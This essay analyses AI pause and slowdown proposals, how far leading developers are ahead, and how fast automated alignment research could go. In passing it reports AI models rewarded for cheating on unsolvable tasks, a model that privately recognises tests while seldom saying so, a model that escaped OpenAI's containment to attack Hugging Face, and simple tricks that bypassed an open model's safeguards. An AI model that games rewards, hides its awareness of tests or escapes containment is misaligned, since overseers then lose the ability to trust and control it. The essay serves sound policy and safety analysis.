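Safer designs may also be slower. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read. Future models might instead reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, which Kokotajlo supposes could be five times as efficient. If a careful developer kept the readable design and progressed at a fifth of its rivals' speed, it would need 30 months to match six months of their work.

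Companies in a race do even routine work less thoroughly. Some of the programming tasks they train their models on are impossible to solve honestly, so a model gets rewarded only if it cheats. The companies try to remove these tasks, but they don't have time to find them all.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year, and that people working without AI help might not finish it in ten. In his view, a billion human-level AIs that think 100 times as fast as people and honestly want to help might need only a few years. But developers would first have to make such AIs, which he thinks would take a couple of years of well-funded work without a race. He believes Plan A would probably allow enough time if governments carried it out very well. Overall, he predicts that the world won't solve these problems in time.

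### The case for stopping altogether

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt. In a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky gave a rough estimate of how long alignment would take. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of that year. He thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the limited sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years. The history of one research problem is weak evidence about another. But even if his estimate is three times too high, alignment would still need 10 years, which is five times the longest lead that any of the earlier plans assumed.

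Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares proposed extending the ban to the necessary computing infrastructure and to research on better algorithms. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they set no end date but seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Researchers at the institute have also drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban research leading towards superintelligence, but let people keep using existing AI applications.

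The institute and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether the world could safely reach expert-level AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute's researchers expect officials to approve an AI that only seems aligned, well before anyone has the honest AI researchers that Plan A relies on. A halt avoids this because officials wouldn't have to approve any new systems. Kokotajlo calls regulators' mistakes his number one concern, and he says that anyone who is really afraid of them should prefer a halt. He prefers Plan A because he expects a halt to collapse eventually, and because a secret project could overtake a world that had stopped completely.

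It is also unclear what people would do with the extra decades. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one supporter of a halt wanted to use them to make people more intelligent. The supporter thought humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. The scenario's author replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years. More intelligent people might also build superintelligence sooner, since many of the people racing to build it are already very clever.

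### Irving's case for slowing down now

Geoffrey Irving wants governments to act before anyone can say how long alignment will take. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and co-founded the research organisation Resolution. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but that it might take 10 to 20.

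Irving says the main companies have similar plans, which are to train models to have good character, use AI to help supervise AI, and monitor the results closely. He thinks this could work. But all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects models to change when they surpass the people supervising them.

Irving described Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022, to show how training can fail to carry over to new tasks. Researchers had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at not giving racist answers. When they taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Sparrow was a weak model, and Irving accepts that better ones generalise better, but he doesn't want to depend on that because he agrees with Yudkowsky that a serious alignment failure may leave no second try.

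He suggests that governments try three measures. Any country can build defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments can also impose a pause of at least a few months just before a dangerous training run, and they can negotiate a longer slowdown by treaty. During the short pause, developers could use safer methods that are two to ten times slower. If a three-month training run took twice as long, a three-month pause would cover the extra time. If it took ten times as long, it would need 27 extra months, which would require something more like the treaty.

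Irving thinks agreement from fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and national leaders, could be enough to slow AI down. He adds that none of the company heads want to be told to slow down alone.

### The time gained and the work to be done

In the discussion of Plan A, a commenter suggested limiting the supply of chips while letting research on algorithms continue, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant said a full halt would aim for more than 25 years.

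The table compares these proposals with a three-month lead. A year of research by people counts as one year's work. A year of research by expert-level AIs whose work people check counts as ten, based on the tenfold speed-up in the September 2026 post on handoff. The table also assumes that Plan A produces such AIs in 2035, halfway through its ten years.

| Proposal | Time gained | Alignment work done, in years at human speed |
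|---|---|---|
| Spend a three-month lead | 3 months | 2.5 |
| Plan A | 10 years | 55 |
| Limit chips only | 15 to 30 years | at least 15 to 30 |
| Halt | more than 25 years | more than 25 |

Plan A would cover the low end of the September post's 25 to 125 years and Yudkowsky's minimum of 30. To cover 125 years, the governments would have to hold the ceiling until 2047. A halt would just about cover the low end, or more if today's models speed up the research. It would gain much more calendar time than Plan A, but less research would get done each year because nobody would build the expert-level AIs.

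Plan A seems to provide far more research labour if people can trust the AIs. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines investing tens of billions of researcher-years in alignment. Kokotajlo's billion AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100 billion years of work in a year. Labour would then hardly be a constraint. The decade is mainly for making the AIs trustworthy and for running experiments that take time however many researchers there are.

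### Hidden chips and better algorithms

A government could sign the deal and secretly keep some chips. Alexander assumes that China hides the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't trace. AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would then need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Whether that is right depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the hidden 1.5 percent would need almost 11 years to do what the other 98.5 percent could do in two months. Kokotajlo's comparison is less reassuring. He thinks that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in a few months. If "a few" means three, the open projects would be only eight times as fast, and the secret project could do their two months' work in 16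 months.

Kokotajlo instead concludes from the same comparison that the world would be even more dangerous without a deal, because if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly, today's companies could do so far more quickly. That is a good reason to want a deal, but it doesn't make the deal last any longer.

Better algorithms would make hidden chips more useful. In his *Time* essay, Yudkowsky wanted the legal limit on computing power to fall as training became more efficient. If the computing power needed to train a dangerous AI halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its starting level after ten years and a billionth after 30. Long before then, inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers. Alexander accepts that once university equipment is enough, no deal can work without trust, which is one reason he wants to finish within a few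 decades.

One critic commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to criminalize spreading advanced AI research. The team replied that Plan A does slow research on algorithms, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret.

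Another critic doubted that regulators could slow this research by more than half. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a change to its training data, and academics suspect the change has made the company's model smarter. Other companies copy the method while the American regulator deals with complaints about biased models and harm to fish. The method is in use everywhere by the time anyone finds signs of scheming.

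Kokotajlo gives an example in which developers are one year from superintelligence in 2029. To delay it until 2040, governments would have to make that year of progress take 11 years. If they only halved the speed of progress, superintelligence would arrive in 2031.

### If the deal collapses

Arms control agreements often fail. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040*'s own analysis gives Plan A about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

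If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 6 percent, giving an agreement a 72 percent chance of lasting five years in good condition but only a 14 percent chance of lasting 30. This favors Plan A over a halt if both are equally fragile. A supporter of a long halt expected relations between the great powers to improve over a century, as they have between France and Germany, which would make the later years safer than the early ones.

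If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if it had never made one, because companies would have built many more data centres in the meantime. Kokotajlo thinks developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. He therefore wants new chips to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. He would also put new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and new Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, where the other side could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland.

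The researcher Tom Davidson doubts this threat would work. Destroying a rival's data centres would invite retaliation against your own, and by then both economies would depend on data centres. A government might therefore cheat, expecting its rival not to carry out the threat. Kokotajlo replied that destroying chips should badly hurt the country that does it, so that countries don't do it over a trade dispute, and that they would still do it if they feared losing everything. He accepted that they might hesitate to do it over a project that was probably safe.

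Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let algorithms improve, because if the deal fails, data centres take a long time to build. Kokotajlo called this reasonable, but pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm and that safer methods may need the extra chips.

A commenter proposed going further and destroying the chip factories and the machines needed to equip them. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so even if an agreement failed, there would be time to negotiate another. The team answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be a much greater threat. The commenter thought that spies would probably find such a project, and that most of its chips would break after about five years anyway.

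### Whether governments would agree

Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. He says its authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, while 80,000 Hours reports their range as 5 to 20 percent.

The United States and China held only one official meeting on AI during the Biden years, in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), American technical experts went to discuss extreme risks from AI, but China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on chip exports, and the talks made no meaningful progress.

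Kokotajlo now thinks the plan should have started with American regulation. Companies spend perhaps half their computing power on research and training, and he would require them to use 80 percent of their total computing power to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Two years of work would then take between eight months and two years longer. China might catch up a little, but he expects it to slow down when American companies do. The requirement would gain less time than Plan A, but Congress could impose it without waiting for China.

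### The cost of waiting

Bostrom argues that delay also leads to deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asks how long the patient should wait for the operation to become safer.

In his basic model, the best delay is

t = (1/r) · ln(p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

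years. Here p is the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers launched it today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly chance of dying from other causes is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Bostrom sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400.

If the risk is 50 percent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years, close to Plan A's decade. With the same rate of progress but a risk of only 20 percent, the best delay is eight months. If the risk is 50 percent but safety work removes only 1 percent of what remains each year, waiting isn't worthwhile. Someone who thinks the danger is high and the research reasonably productive can therefore accept Bostrom's model and still favor a long delay.

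Bostrom reaches shorter delays in a more detailed version of his model, where safety work goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. There he often recommends pausing at that point for a few months or years. All of these models count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and his 2003 paper found that concern for them could justify very long delays.

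Plan A would also make waiting less harmful. Alexander expects the plan's expert-level AIs to cure cancer by 2035, and in Bostrom's models a lower death rate makes longer delays worthwhile. A halt has less of this advantage, although Irving told Reed that people could spend ten years learning to make better use of the models they already have.

Bostrom also worries that governments would manage a pause badly. If they paused too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another. Work could move to secret military projects or less careful countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Plan A is meant to counter secret work with inspections and published research, and to prevent a sudden race after the pause by threatening to destroy new data centres. The plan would still give two governments great power over AI. Kokotajlo thinks the published research would make that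 power hard to abuse, because outsiders could see what values developers were training into their models.

Bostrom compares several kinds of pause and finds the kind in which a leader uses its own lead to pause relatively attractive. It needs no new enforcement system and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries might instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

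## How far ahead the leading developer is

At the end of 2026, the models that anyone can download were about two to seven months behind the leading models on most tests, which roughly fits Bostrom's "few months". The three leading American companies were only weeks apart.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one closely watched score, the Intelligence Index. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. This is how each company's best score changed over the next three weeks:

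| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| October 28 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| November 9 | 65 | 57 | 60 |
| November 18 | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Google took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It led for 12 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable's score of 65 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI moved into second place on November 17 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's score of 61 is for Gemini 4 Neon and comes from a Google slide described by the programmer Simon Willison. Carbon's score rose from 59 to 60 without a new release, so a one-point difference means little.

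Anthropic passed Carbon's score after 12 days, and OpenAI passed it after 20. By December 3, Fable 5.2 had led for 24 days. If either of the two companies trailing Anthropic counts as reckless, L is only weeks, which is too short for either of the five-month plans in the earlier example.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so any reckless actor with enough chips can run it. How far open-weight models lag behind the leading developer's models is therefore a rough guide to L.

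Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a second Artificial Analysis index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

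A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, only 64 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level. Moonshot itself was at most 56 days behind, because Artificial Analysis had already tested the model by October 27. Several other major open-weight models since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

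Other general measurements give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, an independent evaluator. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. However, Epoch AI's 2026 average was a month longer than its October 2025 estimate.

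The lag is mostly longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests, put the gap at four to seven months in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. In attacks on three simulated networks, Kimi matched an Anthropic model released in June, five months before Kimi's weights came out.

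The estimated lead can differ by several months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. I would put more weight on the private tests, because developers can train for public ones, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. When Artificial Analysis moved to mostly private tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

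### A five-month head start in practice

Anthropic has already used a lead of this kind for defence, much as Karnofsky's Magma was supposed to. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software.

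The head start lasted about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 also turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

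The five months were useful even if the defenders didn't finish, because each flaw they fixed in time was one fewer for attackers to use. A pivotal act or an alignment programme that is only 80 percent complete when the rival catches up may be worth much less.

### What the measured gaps miss

All these measurements start from a model's release, but companies have their models earlier. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores in private, and Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold far more powerful models than their public ones. Suppose the leader keeps each model private for five months before release and a follower does so for two. If the follower's releases come three months after the leader's, its actual lag is six months, because the leader also held its model for three months longer. If the follower holds its models longer than the leader does,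 the public gap is larger than the actual lag.

Public rankings can make a developer look much further behind than it is. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model was tenth on the index and that its flagship, due in June, still hadn't appeared. Eight weeks later, Google was first. Google is unlikely to have done all the work for that in eight weeks, so it was probably much closer to the lead in September than its public models suggested.

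Differences in computing power matter most once the leader halts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese company that keeps up with so much less hardware may be getting much of its progress from other people's ideas. If so, Moonshot may resemble the dependent follower in Gan's model, and its 93-day lag would double to about six months once the leader stopped, just enough for a five-month plan. Gan also models a follower with as many chips as the leader, and that follower caught up in less time than its calendar lag. OpenAI and Google are probably closer to this second case.

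Followers learn partly from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to work out how to produce such answers itself. If the leader withdrew its best model from sale, rivals would keep the answers they had already collected but couldn't learn from newer models. They may therefore be worse at working alone than their present lag suggests.

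The scores are also weak evidence of who will first have an AI that can do alignment research. The closest measure in the Intelligence Index is a set of 70 scientific research tasks. In October, GPT-6 Astra completed 63 percent of them and Kimi 34 percent, while the best model whose weights were already public completed 13 percent. On these tasks the followers look much further behind than on the index as a whole. But each task has a fixed set of tests to pass, so the tasks don't measure judgement about what to work on, which Africa expects people to keep supplying.

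Which developer leads can also depend on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including alignment and AI self-improvement, although Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index at the time. If the two companies are this close, neither can be sure it has a lead to use.

### How theft can end a lead

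Stolen weights are most useful to a thief with few chips, who would otherwise take the longest to train the model. A thief who has only the methods still has to do that training. If the leader's training run took three months, a thief with a seventh of the leader's chips would need about 21 months to repeat it, assuming that training time depends only on the number of chips.

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at its highest effort setting but only 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. A thief short of chips could run the model at high effort on a few tasks or at low effort on many, but couldn't match the leader's thousands of virtual researchers. This might keep the thief from racing ahead, but if the stolen system is itself dangerous, a single careless deployment would be enough to end the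 time available for research.

Theft of a model does more harm if the leader has halted development. While the leader is still improving its models, a stolen copy is soon out of date. If the leader stops for six months, the copy stays as good as the leader's best model throughout.

The attackers' tools are also improving. On AISI's and Epoch AI's figures, a leader has to protect its weights from attackers who can use freely available models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI's newest simulated networks had stronger defences than its earlier ones, but Kimi still did about as well on them as the closed model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. The threat can also come from inside. The model that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's containment even though the company was deliberately testing it. This doesn't show that anyone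 could have taken OpenAI's weights.

### Yudkowsky's guess and the real followers

In Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario, a second developer caught up after about a year, and Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies caught up within about two. Real competitors have been faster. The second and third companies are weeks behind the leader, and open-weight models follow within months. Moonshot publishes its weights, so intelligence agencies don't need to steal them. Hobbyists have also caught up faster than in the scenario, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best closed models within a year.

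Yudkowsky was guessing about a system that could destroy the world, but these measurements cover less capable commercial models. A company that made a large discovery and kept it secret could still get a year's lead. Without such a discovery, the present gaps support his claim that followers arrive quickly. They also make his plan harder, because a developer attempting a pivotal act would have even less time than he allowed.

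### Whether a short lead can grow

A lead of months would matter more if it tended to grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February report for the research institute RAND, models a leading and a following economy to find out when it does. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the two change at these rates:

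change in x = λ₁x + βz

change in z = ρx + λ₂z

Here β is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use. Both λs are negative if followers tend to catch up. The lead is temporary if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

If AI speeds up its own improvement enough to make λ₁ positive while λ₂ stays negative, the second condition fails and the lead grows. The lead can also grow without this acceleration. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.2 a year, so followers copy quickly, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Because βρ (0.81) is far more than λ₁λ₂ (0.04), the gap would roughly double every year until hardware ran short. Even then, the follower could keep falling behind, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware.

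Sytsma gave four example economies the same six-month head start and tracked them for 20 years. The follower caught up in one, the gap persisted without growing explosively in another, and it grew explosively in the other two. The length of a lead therefore doesn't determine whether it will last.

The growth is slow compared with the time either plan needs, though. The highest value Sytsma allows for λ₁ is 0.5 a year. At that rate, and without the other feedback, an advantage grows by 28 percent in six months. This value of λ₁ assumes that three quarters of the leader's gain from automated research leaks to the follower. If nothing leaked, λ₁ would be about 2.1 and the advantage would nearly triple in six months, so good security could matter more to the size of a lead than a faster start.

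A leader that halts its capability research also gives up the growth that comes from AI improving AI. It can still sell its existing models and buy chips with the income, which preserves some of the economic feedback.

Economic dominance might not give the leader any more time either. A reckless rival that needs six months to reach the leader's present level still needs six months if the leader moves ten times further ahead in the meantime. The leader's growth delays the rival only if it takes away something the rival needs, such as chips, staff or customers, or if the leader uses its strength to stop the rival directly. Sytsma's model leaves out alignment failures and loss of control, so it can't show whether the leader would survive its own growth.

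Sytsma also finds that a follower gains most by acting while the gap is still small, and that a lead driven by an intelligence explosion is generally hard to stop once it has begun. A rival government that believed this would have good reason to steal from the leader or sabotage it early, possibly during the months the leader had set aside for alignment research.

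## How long the research window lasts and how much work fits in it

A lead in months measures how long a rival needs to catch up. The capability gap between the two developers' systems during that time depends on takeoff speed. A faster takeoff makes a pivotal act easier in some ways but leaves less time for alignment research.

### A three-month lead in a slow and a fast takeoff

In an invented example, a reckless rival reaches every level of capability three months after the leader could first have reached it. The climb begins with AI that does research as well as top human experts and ends with AI far beyond them. Progress is even, systems become dangerous halfway up, and a pivotal act needs a system from the top. The same lead then gives very different results if the climb takes a year or a month:

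| | Twelve-month climb | One-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's position when the leader reaches the top | Three quarters of the way up | Two months short of the start |
| Time for the act before the rival has a dangerous system | None, because the rival got one three months earlier | Two and a half months |
| Research window if the leader keeps climbing | Six months | Two weeks |
| Research window if the leader stops at the start | Nine months | Three and a half months |

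In the slow takeoff, the act comes too late because the rival's system is already dangerous. The rival is also nearly as capable as the leader by then, so it could defend its computers or attempt an act of its own. To reach the top before the rival's system becomes dangerous, the leader needs a lead longer than half the time the climb takes. Otherwise it has to find an act that a weaker system can carry out.

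In the fast takeoff, the rival hasn't reached human-level research when the leader has its strongest system. But the leader has had only a month to study the systems leading up to it, and must align it and carry out the pivotal act within ten or eleven weeks. In the slow takeoff, the leader would have had a year to do much of the alignment work beforehand.

For automated alignment research, stopping adds three months in both cases, which makes the window 1.5 times as long in the slow takeoff and seven times as long in the fast one. Stopping in time is also much harder in a fast takeoff. A week's delay in stopping takes the leader through about 2 percent of a twelve-month climb, but almost a quarter of a one-month climb. In the one-month climb, that is nearly half the distance to a dangerous system.

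Real progress would probably speed up along the way. In Gan's model, the first half of the distance takes five sixths of the time, or ten months of a twelve-month climb. The research window would then last ten months if the leader kept going and 13 if it stopped at the start. The leader would also have one month for the act, because the rival would be just short of halfway when the leader reached the top. These figures are better for both plans but depend on the danger starting halfway up. If it started a quarter of the way up, the rival would have a dangerous system well before the leader could act.

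### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that determine whether the research finishes in time. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built, and its safety range is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. In the capability loop, better AI does more of the research that produces still better AI, so the frontier rises faster. In the safety loop, better AI helps developers do alignment research, measure risks and coordinate with each other. The frontier has to stay within the safety range all the way to superintelligence, so the safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or slow it down.

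Suppose that without AI speeding up research, the frontier would take six months to reach the edge of today's safety range, and the safety range would grow as fast as the frontier advances. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only one and a half times as fast, the six-month margin shrinks by half a month every month and lasts a year. Greenblatt expects speed-ups of about 15-fold for capability research and 5-fold for safety research just before the pause in his plan. At those speeds, the same margin would last 18 days.

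*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research. Capability researchers can give an AI a score to improve, and a model can't easily fake the ability to solve problems with known answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best models' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. Alignment researchers have few such scores, because honesty, avoiding power-seeking and accepting correction are hard to define or measure. They also have to answer conceptual questions that capability researchers can ignore, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to disagree.

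A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. Lermen cites measurements of Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that showed signs that it recognised a test in 29 percent of test transcripts, although it mentioned this recognition in only about 1 percent. An automated researcher that raises a model's safety score might therefore have made the model better at spotting tests.

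Lermen also estimates how much of the AI researchers' output people could read. If 10,000 AI researchers each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of AI researchers grew as fast as the world's AI computing power, that share would fall to about a millionth within four years. Developers would need AI to summarise the rest, but they could rely on the summaries only if that AI was aligned.

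This comparison probably overstates how much people need to read. The head of a human laboratory can learn a lot from the results and a few repeated experiments without reading the staff's every thought. But that works best when the researchers are honest and the results are easy to interpret. Carlsmith hopes that evaluation problems will slow capability research too, but there is less reason to expect this if most capability research has good metrics.

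Lermen's model of the capability loop is simple. If C is AI's research ability and its rate of improvement is proportional to C, then

dC/dt = kC

and C grows exponentially. With a fixed k, each doubling takes as long as the last, so the equation alone doesn't predict a one-month climb. Lermen thinks doubling times could shrink, but acknowledges that progress might run into slow experiments, limited data and hardware, or a shortage of new ideas.

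### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the capability loop. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

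METR's estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

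The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks also had clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend but little of the evidence for what caused it.

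When progress runs at twice the old pace, a rival three months behind must make up what used to be six months of progress. Likewise, a leader that stops a month late goes too far by what used to be two months of progress.

Developers may not know when they have passed the right stopping point. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had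 observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought METR's figures showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier date, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR and a company with full access to its own data can disagree about this, neither could be relied on to notice the right week to stop in a one-month climb. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, even as they improve.

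### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra calculates how much help researchers must be getting from AI for this to be true. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

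Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't change, speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the present increase in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

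In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that this gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, but the chips researchers use for experiments are a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, a faster takeoff will need many more chips as well as better AI researchers.

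The same limit applies to alignment research. Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment chips^0.45

If alignment research follows this pattern of diminishing returns, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. To get a tenfold speed-up from labour alone, a company would need about 66 times as much.

A leader that halts can do better, because it can move its chips from capability experiments to alignment experiments. If alignment had 5 percent of the experiment chips before the halt and gets all of them afterwards, it has 20 times as many. With ten times the labour as well, alignment research would make almost 14 times as much progress. A company that pursues both kinds of research at full speed doesn't get this benefit.

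The recent acceleration may have causes other than AI labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can speed up progress without starting a feedback loop. METR also thinks that other causes probably mattered in late 2025, but that AI's help explains most of the speed-up now.

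### Choosing which experiment to run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can take over the choice of experiments in addition to the coding. It has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and aligning a model against hostile prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt for comparison.

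Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it would need less than half the chip time to reach the same score. Results varied widely across the eight tasks, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

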